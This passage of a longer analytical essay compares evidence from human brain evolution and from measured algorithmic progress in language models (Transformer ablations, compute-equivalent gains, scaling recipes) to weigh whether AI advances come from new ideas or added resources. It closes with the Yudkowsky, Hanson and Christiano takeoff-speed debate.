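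The total is only about 8 per cent below the prediction. Some of this accuracy must be luck, because the largest brain in the first primate sample was a macaque's, which weighs less than 100 grams, and a small error in the exponent would have moved the prediction by 10 or 20 billion neurons. The rule is least accurate for the cortex, the outer layer that handles much of our reasoning and language, where humans have fewer neurons than it predicts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if evolution had given humans extra cortical neurons. The cortical count is also uncertain, as *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies whose averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion.

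Particular regions may still have grown out of proportion, though the evidence for the prefrontal cortex, the region most involved in planning, is disputed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats old figures from the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann that put it at nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel says modern measurements have overturned the idea that the human prefrontal cortex is unusually large. In any case, a count of neurons can't show how they connect.

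By her estimate, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Yet our advantage over gorillas is far greater than theirs over baboons. She suggests that ability grows much faster than the number of neurons because neurons work in combination, perhaps with a threshold. Someone who thinks humans gained a new ability can reply that the step from gorillas to humans added something that the step from baboons to gorillas did not. The neuron counts are compatible with either explanation.

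*Homo floresiensis*, a species about a metre tall that lived in Indonesia until some 50,000 years ago, is hard to reconcile with the view that brain size alone explains intelligence. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that it had sophisticated tools and a brain of only about 430 cubic centimetres. We can't count a fossil's neurons, so we can't rule out that its brain was unusually dense with them. Brain size and neuron number do tend to change together under selection, at least in fish. In *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019) compared guppies from breeding lines whose relative brain mass differed by more than 15 per cent, and found a matching difference in neuron number.

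### How more capacity could produce new abilities

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) try to explain how a difference in quantity could become a difference in kind. They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They think humans inherit more of it than other animals, and that no special faculty for language, tools or social life is necessary to explain the difference.

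Their simplest example is the pattern ABAB. Nobody can tell that AB repeats after seeing only A, B and A, so an animal that can hold three items in memory will never find the rule, however long it tries. They also searched for the shortest computer program that produces each possible sequence of symbols. For very short sequences, the program was generally no shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorize them. Programs that captured a pattern became shorter than the data once the learner could remember more than four or five items. A small increase in memory at that point would make many rules learnable.

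The theory also implies that species should differ on simple tasks unrelated to language or social life. In one task, the animal finds food by tipping over the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys needed 3,508 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. In another study, researchers gave a child and a bonobo similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood word order but had trouble with long requests, such as one to hand over both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

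These results fit the theory, though they don't isolate capacity. Young children already know words such as "same" and "different", which may help them with the odd object. Chimpanzees also sometimes remember more than the theory predicts. After a year of practice at touching briefly flashed numerals in order, they generally performed within the human range with five items, so a limit of three or four can't fully explain their lack of grammar. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that apes usually do much worse than people on memory tasks, but they acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly, which makes the theory hard to refute.

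They also support their case with modern neural networks, which have improved with more data and more parameters. Someone who cites their theory as evidence that networks will keep improving as they get larger is therefore partly counting the same evidence twice.

### Relational reasoning and language

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human minds differ from animal minds in kind. They accepted that animals perceive many similarities and relations, but thought only humans can reason about the *roles* things play in a relation, whatever the things look like. For example, a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse because each animal lives in its house. They argued that this ability underlies much of what is distinctive about human tool use, language and understanding of other minds.

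In a common test, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and must choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli objected that an animal could pass by noticing how varied each display looks, without thinking about sameness. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that chimpanzees do much better on such tests after learning a token for "same", that crows can learn to pass, and that children under five often fail unless somebody gives them the word. They conclude that the ability comes in degrees. Their evidence is strong against the claim that only humans can pass these tests, but weaker against the claim that only humans reason about roles, since the crows could also have passed by noticing variety.

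The case for language usually rests on recursion, which means applying an operation to its own output. Some linguists think a single operation, which joins two elements into a unit, is enough to build sentences. To make "Wendy ate marshmallows", it joins "ate" to "marshmallows" and then joins the result to "Wendy". It can repeat without limit, so a finite vocabulary yields infinitely many sentences. The archaeologist John Hoffecker extends this idea to human thought in general, and says that among other animals only male humpback whales have anything similar, in their songs. If one mutation produced the operation, as some have proposed, human evolution would contain something close to the sudden, decisive insight that many people expect in AI.

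Tattersall also gives language the main role, but his account doesn't require a mutation. He thinks people invented language spontaneously, using brains that had evolved for other reasons, and that it made them think in symbols. Because brains have since shrunk, he regards modern thought as a departure from the long trend towards larger brains. The shrinkage suggests that recent progress didn't come from larger brains, but speech leaves no fossils, so the evidence for a sudden invention is indirect.

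Critics doubt that recursion separates humans so sharply from other animals. People struggle with sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which has only two levels of embedding. In one experiment, people from the Amazon and the United States tended to group symbols hierarchically without prompting, while macaques did so only after extra training. The difference seems to be more in how easily each species learns to do this than in whether macaques can do it at all.

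### Accumulated culture

Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes less from the individual brain than from sharing information within communities and across generations. People copy techniques that nobody in the group could have invented alone, occasionally improve them, and pass them on. On this account, a person cut off from other people's knowledge shouldn't be much better than other apes at surviving in an unfamiliar place, and an isolated group should gradually lose its skills.

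Henrich's best-known evidence for the first prediction comes from lost explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food at Cooper's Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied them by eating a fern called nardoo, but apparently missed the steps that make it safe, and both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Such cases illustrate the prediction more than they test it, because explorers who survived similar disasters are less likely to be included and starving people function less well than usual.

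In 2004 Henrich published a mathematical model of the second prediction. Each generation, *N* people try to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy is worse than the original by an amount *α*, but copies vary, with a spread *β*, and a few turn out better. Average skill then changes each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

If *α* is 7 and *β* is 1, a group of 100 loses about 1.8 units of skill per generation and a group of 10,000 gains about 2.8. Groups start to gain skill at about 600 people. Everyone in the model has the same brain, so a steady increase in population alone can turn a loss of skill into a gain. Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, whose people seem to have lost some complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia. Other archaeologists dispute both the losses and the explanation, and studies of other societies have found mixed evidence that larger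 populations have more complex tools.

The cultural account still requires a biological difference, since apes raised among people don't learn to talk or farm. The difference could be modest if it only had to make copying reliable enough for improvements to build up. Language, larger capacity and better reasoning about relations would all help make copying reliable. So the three accounts could each be partly right, and the main dispute is over which change made the others useful.

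### How the case enters the AI debate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to gain abilities very abruptly, argued in 2008 that the gap between humans and chimpanzees, despite their similar DNA, "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence (quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*). He compared general intelligence to a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he added that evolution had kept making hominins smarter without needing ever larger increases in brain size or ever longer periods of time, so the returns on better brains had not fallen steeply.

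Robin Hanson, who expects AI progress to come from many small advances by many teams, gives most of the credit to culture. He divides human history into periods of roughly steady growth, with the economy doubling about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up enormously twice, but whole societies shared in it. But he allows on Overcoming Bias that the origin of humans may be an exception to the rule that innovation comes in small pieces.

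Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects fast but continuous progress, accepts part of Yudkowsky's argument. He writes that if evolution had mainly been selecting for technological ability, the chimpanzee case would suggest that tripling compute and adding a little fine-tuning can transform what a system can do. But he thinks evolution was selecting chimpanzees for other things, so there was little pressure for simple changes that might have made them much better at science or technology.

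In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and the long-term future, combined scaling and culture in one explanation. He compared brain size to the size of a neural network and childhood to its training. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes years to train, which is a disadvantage for an animal that will probably die young and has little to learn from others. Once hominins had some language and technology, larger brains and longer childhoods became more useful, and these in turn led to more language and technology. This feedback would explain the accelerating growth that Püschel and colleagues found, but many other kinds of feedback would too.

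### Whether the inference holds

Christiano's objection seems correct but limited. Suppose a company spends decades improving calculators for accountants, then someone finds that a small change lets the calculators play chess. Their chess ability will jump, but only because nobody had been working on it. AI Impacts similarly found that jumps in technology were more common in features that were not a product's main purpose. AI companies work directly on skills such as programming, so those skills should improve more smoothly than technology did among primates. The objection is less reassuring about abilities that developers neither train for nor measure.

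It also relies on how strongly selection favoured intelligence at different times, which nobody has measured. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* claims that evolution briefly switched to favouring intelligence, which then grew quickly but continuously. Fossils show how fast brains grew, but not whether growth sped up because selection became stronger or because each improvement became more useful. Yudkowsky's and Christiano's arguments depend on different explanations.

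Human evolution is also hard to use as evidence about whether gains in intelligence need conceptual revolutions, because natural selection has no theories to replace. The nearest equivalent to a new idea would be a new way of organizing the brain, and the nearest equivalent to more resources would be more neurons. On that comparison, Herculano-Houzel's neuron counts favour resources. But natural selection can generally reach a complex organ only through small changes that are each useful or at least harmless, so human intelligence would have had to evolve gradually even if engineers could reach it more easily with one large idea. Christiano has cited evolution's gradual path as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI, but it is a weak reason because of this constraint.

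The last few thousand years are different because people have theories. Writing, algebra and experimental science were new ideas that spread among people whose brains had hardly changed. They are good evidence that conceptual revolutions can help an existing kind of mind achieve more, but they came after the general intelligence that most forecasters want to explain.

Finally, we know of only one case in which human-level intelligence evolved, and it is our own. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that any species able to ask how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did. Even if it evolves on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet will find that every necessary step happened in their past. Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence. Crows and apes became good problem-solvers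 separately, and several lines of *Homo* grew large brains, so those steps probably didn't need extraordinary luck. But only one lineage went on to build steam engines, and we can't calculate from a single case how often that would happen.

The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has close to the number of neurons we would expect in a primate brain of that size. It evolved without anyone understanding intelligence, and humans have since changed the whole planet. Even with the limits above, this is a reason not to assume that a modest change in an AI system must have modest effects, or that its developers will need a theory of intelligence first. It doesn't show which change would have large effects, or how long that change would take to find. Humans took about six million years to evolve from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, and there is no agreed way to convert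 that into years of research.

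## Experiments that measure which ideas made language models more efficient

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To measure how much one idea in its design helps, AI researchers can take the idea out, train the model again and see how much worse it gets. Nobody can do this with human intelligence, because it evolved once and the process can't be rerun with a step left out.

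### Measuring an idea in compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for a given performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method needs

If the old method needs 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain score and the new one needs 2.5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 4.

Researchers usually score a language model by its loss. Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 200. No model can reach a loss of zero, because most texts could continue in several ways.

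In an ablation, researchers remove one component from a complete model, or swap it for an older equivalent, and retrain. If the altered model needs 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss, the component's efficiency gain is 1.5.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the total gain in efficiency without retraining old models. They collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), the amount of text it learned from and its publication date, which stands in for better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months. Their estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though later writers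 often treat this figure as the gain from 2012 to 2023.

Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and no pair of models in their data shows a gain close to that size. Their 90 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months. Over nine years, a halving time of 22 months would give a gain of only about 30-fold, while one of 2 months would give an absurd 17-digit gain.

Their equation also assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, which partly explains why the trend is smooth. When they let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year, they estimated much faster progress after the change if the year was 2017, but choosing other years made little difference. They had too little data to detect smaller changes.

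Other estimates of the rate are similar. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three with halving times between six and eight months, though one is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Even if these estimates are all correct, they don't show which ideas produced the gains.

### Small gains in small models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to try to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. They began with ablations on a small, 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They compared the altered versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

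| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Using AdamW, a method for adjusting the parameters, instead of a simpler one | 1.67 |
| Encoding word order by rotation instead of by adding fixed waves | 1.44 |
| Using a newer function (SwiGLU) inside the layers | 1.17 |
| Using a simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09 |
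| Changing the schedule that sets how large each adjustment is | under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. If each improvement worked independently, multiplying their gains by the gain from replacing the older LSTM design with an early Transformer would give a 21.7-fold total. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM directly with the modern Transformer, they measured only a 7.9-fold gain. In their analogy, a modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the Model T did, because the other parts don't suit the engine. The test would therefore exaggerate what better engines had contributed.

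The size of the overlap is uncertain. Multiplying the separate gains from four of the changes since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55 times. Curves fitted to many training runs give 1.33 times, but a comparison of individual runs gives 2.7 times.

The gains fall far short of 22,000 on any of these figures. Gundlach and colleagues also included published estimates for three improvements that they could not easily test: better training data (a factor of about 3), better ways of dividing text into tokens (about 1.6) and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token (about 2). Multiplying these by 7.9 gives a total of about 76, and 22,000 is still some 290 times larger.

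### Two changes that help more at larger scale

The missing factor might come from scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues found two.

The larger one was the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. To use a word from a hundred tokens ago, it must have preserved the information through a hundred updates. A Transformer uses attention instead. For each token, it calculates how relevant every earlier token is and takes a weighted average of their information, so a distant word is only one step away. During training it can also process all the tokens in a text at once, which suits GPUs.

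Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million. They estimated that 1.9 of the loss was unavoidable and found that the rest followed a power law:

loss − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is compute, *A* is a constant for each design, and *α* is the scaling exponent, which sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times the compute cuts the avoidable part of the loss by about 19 per cent for the Transformer and 14 per cent for the LSTM.

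This small difference compounds as compute grows. For every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to match its loss, so the Transformer's advantage more than doubles. On the fitted curves, that advantage was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, and it would have been about 77-fold at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017.

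Improvements to Transformers since 2017 hardly changed the exponent. An early-style Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close enough to the modern Transformer's 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the later improvements as equally useful at every scale. If the small difference is real, the efficiency gain from these improvements would grow by a little less than a factor of two between 10¹⁶ and 10²² FLOP.

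The other scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. Their formula implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who called their model Chinchilla, found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Later researchers traced the discrepancy partly to the small models in the Kaplan study and to how it counted parameters. The two recipes work about equally well for small models, but the 2020 recipe wastes more compute as scale increases.

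### Dividing up the gain

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total efficiency gain over an LSTM is about 3,360-fold.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 | ln 352 / ln 3,360 ≈ 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | ln 3.7 / ln 3,360 ≈ 16% |
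| Mixture of experts and the smaller changes | 2.6 | ln 2.6 / ln 3,360 ≈ 12% |

Efficiency gains are compared in logarithms because they multiply. Suppose a training run costs $1,000, one idea makes it ten times cheaper and another makes it twice as cheap. If the tenfold idea comes first, it saves $900 and the twofold idea saves $50. If the twofold idea comes first, it saves $500 and the tenfold idea saves $450. Each idea's share of the dollar savings depends on the order, but the tenfold idea always accounts for 77 per cent of the logarithmic gain.

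Measuring efficiency gains in logarithms also suits what people usually want from AI, which is capability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that a capability index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, rises by about the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. If so, a change that accounts for 72 per cent of the efficiency gain in logarithms also accounts for about 72 per cent of the index's improvement from better methods.

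The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than 3,360. Better data and tokens might explain most of the difference. The published estimates for them multiply to about 5, but Gundlach and colleagues considered these estimates too uncertain to include. The rest could come from many small improvements or an error in the exponents.

The 22,000 could also be wrong. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that it may be about ten times too high, because the models with better methods also tended to have more compute. In that case there would be nothing left to explain. But a mismatch in dates makes the unexplained factor too low. Ho and colleagues' figure covers nine years, and Gundlach and colleagues compare it with their own total for eleven. At one halving every eight months, eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000 and raise the unexplained factor to nearly 28.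 The factor of 6.5 is therefore a poor estimate of how much the small ideas contributed.

### Whether progress was really so concentrated

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement separated by rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new architectures. This would support the view that AI needs further conceptual revolutions.

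But the experiments used very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Reaching 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extrapolating the curve to about 65,000 times as much compute. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total gain would be between 485 and 35,860, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. Holding the constant *A* fixed instead gives a range from 17 to 2.16 million, but it also changes the predictions for models that Gundlach and colleagues actually trained, so the narrower range seems fairer. The two large changes still account for most of the gain in every case.

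The Kaplan study also fitted curves to small models, and some of its exponents turned out to be wrong for large ones, which is a reason for caution about the method.

The comparison may also favor Transformers because researchers have spent years learning how to train large ones and have published very little about training large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each design, but they did not try every other setting at every size, and they left out newer versions of the LSTM. More work on the LSTM might improve its exponent, which would lower the figure of 352. But the experiments used passages of only 128 tokens, so they may understate the Transformer's advantage, which seems to be larger on long texts.

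Ho and colleagues' estimate of the Transformer's contribution is much lower. Their statistical model gives an 8.4-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 9.6-fold gain at 10²⁵, or about 23 per cent of all algorithmic progress measured in logarithms. The two estimates differ about fortyfold at nearly the same scale. This may be partly because their main equation uses the same scaling exponents for all designs, so the Transformer's advantage can hardly grow with compute. Since compute rose every year, any growth in that advantage could have appeared in the equation as an effect of time.

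The same possibility weakens an argument against concentration. Ho and colleagues considered whether the Transformer was a pivotal innovation followed only by minor ones, but found this less convincing because progress did not clearly slow after 2018. Gundlach and colleagues can reply that the compute behind notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so the advantage of Transformers over LSTMs would have kept growing even if nobody had improved the Transformer.

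The measured rate of progress depends heavily on which old model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains one mixture-of-experts Transformer after another, using the same methods but more compute each year. These models become 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison the growth rate is zero. A forecaster who extends the LSTM trend might predict it correctly and still see no improvement over current methods.

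The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy chosen as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly better methods reduced the compute a program needs to classify pictures. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 per cent accuracy, but in less than a month for 88 per cent.

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data. They also tested no methods from after 2023, which excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Data may matter more than architecture. One study they cite claims a tenfold gain for a single carefully filtered dataset, although most of the older datasets it compared were within a factor of three of one another.

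The experiments suggest that one change of architecture probably contributed more than any other method in this period, though the figure of 72 per cent is too precise. They are much weaker evidence that future gains need new architectures. That claim generalizes from two past changes, and the Chinchilla recipe corrected a measurement within existing ideas without introducing a new kind of network.

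Crediting the Transformer's whole gain to an idea is also misleading, because most of the gain would never have appeared without extra compute. On these estimates, the Transformer made the smallest models about 8 times more efficient and models at the scale of 2023 several hundred times more efficient. Developers could have had the extra compute without the Transformer, but they would have used it much less well. In the terms of the Great Eastern and the nuclear bomb, the Transformer was a new method whose benefits arrived gradually, as people paid for larger models.

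### Was the Transformer a new idea?

Ashish Vaswani and seven co-authors, most of them at Google, introduced the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), a paper about machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already added attention to a recurrent network for translation in 2014, so that it could look back at the relevant words of the original sentence while it wrote each word of the translation. Other researchers then applied attention within a single text. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of Vaswani's co-authors, had also helped write a 2016 paper that used attention, without a recurrent network, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

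Vaswani and his co-authors removed the recurrent network from translation altogether and built the whole model around attention. They claimed to be the first to do this for a system that turns one sequence into another. One of their main reasons was that a recurrent network has to process tokens in order, which makes poor use of GPUs. They also ran several attention calculations side by side in each layer, and they borrowed methods from earlier work to keep deep networks trainable.

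Judged by its parts, the Transformer was largely a recombination of existing ideas, like MacIntyre's flying machine. A researcher in 2016 could have understood the prediction "somebody will build a good translation system from attention alone", and a few were close to trying it. So the Transformer was not an unknown unknown in the way the wheel was in MacIntyre's story.

Its effect on the field was closer to a revolution. Within a few years, most language researchers had changed the kind of network they built, and the 2017 paper became an exemplar in Kuhn's sense. Yet it is doubtful that the Transformer made possible results that the old ideas could not reach. On Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, an LSTM would need about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match an early Transformer that had used 1.3 × 10²². That was far too expensive in 2017, but Ho and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2024 at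 about 10²⁵. If the extrapolation is right, the old idea could have reached the same loss several years later and at enormous cost. (It might also have taken an impractically long time, because the LSTM can't process a text all at once.)

This discovery may be best described as a recombination with an unexpectedly large effect. People could have described its content beforehand, but they could not have known that the design would keep improving as developers gave it a thousand or a million times more compute.

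### When the first change does most of the work

In a more recent case, most of the gain also came from one change, but for a less interesting reason. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a language model design a network for classifying pictures. Over about ten weeks, the agent proposed and tested roughly a hundred changes. For each one, it wrote the code, trained the network and kept the change only if accuracy improved.

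On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, accuracy rose from 69.67 to 96.59 per cent. The first change the agent kept added 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points, or about four-fifths. All the adjustments to training added a combined 2.58 points, and most of the remaining changes added a fraction of a point each.

That first change added a feedforward layer, which processes each token separately after attention has combined information from several. Nearly every Transformer since 2017 has had one, but the agent's starting network lacked it. Safdar and Saadeldin say that the agent chose its ideas from published research and did not invent them. Concentrated gains can therefore come from a weak starting point as well as from a rare insight, which matters when measuring progress from an old LSTM.

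Part of the improvement may have come from size, because the network also grew from 1.72 million parameters to 5.81 million. The first change's share of the improvement also depends on the measure. The first change cut the error rate from 30.3 per cent to 8.9, and the later refinements cut it to 3.4. The first cut is about four-fifths of the total fall in percentage points, but only about 56 per cent of the fall in the logarithm of the error rate. On the logarithmic measure, the first change still contributes more than any other, but the later refinements look much more important, because together they removed more than half of the remaining errors.

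This was one run by one agent on one problem, so it can't show how often gains are concentrated. It does include some choices whose effects reversed at a larger scale. The small network's accuracy rose by 0.68 points when the agent stopped training it on blends of two pictures, but the same technique raised accuracy by 0.77 points on a larger network with a harder set of pictures. The agent did not reconsider its earlier choices until the researchers told it to.

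### The cost of finding an idea and of recognizing it

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 improvements. He chose improvements that the developers of two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, had adopted. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper.

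Vaswani and his co-authors used only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to develop the Transformer, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Of the 27 improvements that took a significant amount of compute, only three took less than the Transformer. Nine others took almost none, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, although some of these needed many chips for a short test. Barnett found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 improvements without using more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

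This seems to support the view that ideas are a separate ingredient from resources. But Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. He also counted each improvement once, whatever its value, so half of the improvements could account for much more or much less than half of the progress. Among improvements that took significant compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, which would also constrain AI systems that do AI research.

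Discovering a method can take little compute even when measuring its value takes a lot. Suppose a new design needs twice as much compute as the standard one when researchers test it at 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain is 0.5. Suppose the gain then grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, about the rate that the LSTM and Transformer exponents imply. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the gain is 1.2, which could easily be mistaken for noise. At 10²² FLOP it is about 40. A team that tests ideas at 10¹⁷ FLOP and keeps only those that help will discard this design.

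Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may exist. The Transformer's advantage was easier to recognize because it was already well ahead at the scale of 2017, and researchers adopted it quickly without knowing how large that advantage would become. Nobody knows how many other methods looked worse in small tests and were never tested at a larger scale. Some may already be published, with their effects at that scale still unknown. A forecaster who asks only when somebody will think of the next important idea would miss them.

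Researchers can partly solve this problem by testing an idea at several sizes. In the example above, the gain would be about 0.09 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 0.21 at 10¹⁶ and 0.5 at 10¹⁷, so a careful team might notice the increase and run a larger test. But the team would have to trust an exponent measured on small models, as readers of the Kaplan study did. Hoffmann and colleagues used about 10²³ FLOP for the experiments that corrected the Kaplan study, about 2,600 times as much as the Transformer paper had needed.

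## The record of AI capabilities against rival predictions

The Transformer's benefits arrived gradually, as developers paid for larger models. Other advances in AI have looked more sudden, and people who disagree about AI's future also disagree about what those advances mean. The argument goes back to late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The AI researchers Paul Christiano and Steven Byrnes later made their own predictions.

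### What the rival views predict

Yudkowsky predicted what he called "FOOM", in which one AI system would become far smarter than anything else around within weeks or even hours. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review that scored the debate's predictions, he thought about ten insights separated existing AI from human-level intelligence, though it might be just one or two important ones. He didn't expect the system to need much hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

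He relied partly on the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and partly on self-improvement, in which an AI that found a better way to think could use it to look for the next one. He also expected each project's improvements to stay inside that project, because AI designs in 2008 had so little in common that a change to one hardly helped another.

A related argument is that intelligence may be simple. If it is both simple and valuable, somebody might discover it in one step, and that step would bring a huge gain. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* replies that people have invented many simple things before, yet large jumps are rare. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

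Hanson expected AI to advance through many small innovations by many teams, as most technologies do. He thought that even a tool built on a large insight usually needs thousands of small ones before it works well. Designs in a new industry vary wildly at first and then converge, as cars did after a period when some ran on steam. He expected that once AI designs had converged, teams could share improvements and no single team would get far ahead. He also thought powerful systems would need plenty of hardware and a lot of accumulated knowledge, which he called "content".

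In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) still considered it rare for advances to be very lumpy, for a technology to improve abilities broadly, and for a single project to keep a powerful technology secret for long. Yudkowsky's scenario seems to need all three. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance of all three would be 0.1 per cent. They probably aren't independent, though. A reader noted that the ability to self-improve would tend to make progress fast as well as broad. If the first two always came together, the chance of all three would be 1 per cent.

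Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will usually build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would already transform the economy. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with roughly 3 per cent now.

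He gave two further reasons in a discussion among Christiano, Ngo and colleagues. Making a technology valuable generally takes a lot of work, and where the rewards are large, many people will already be doing that work. The Wright brothers had few competitors because their aeroplane was worth little until engineers had greatly improved it. AI is now a big industry, so somebody should already have made any large gain that was easy to get.

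Yudkowsky accepts that inventions have precursors but thinks the precursors have much less effect. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he pointed out that the uranium pile was almost critical an hour before the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions. He also expects regulation to keep weaker AI from changing the economy much, so that output will grow at its usual rate until a sufficiently powerful system exists.

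These two forecasts are hard to test against the record so far. World output hasn't yet doubled within a four-year period, but Christiano didn't say when it would, and Yudkowsky thinks it won't before the decisive moment. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, so a single sudden gain wouldn't refute him.

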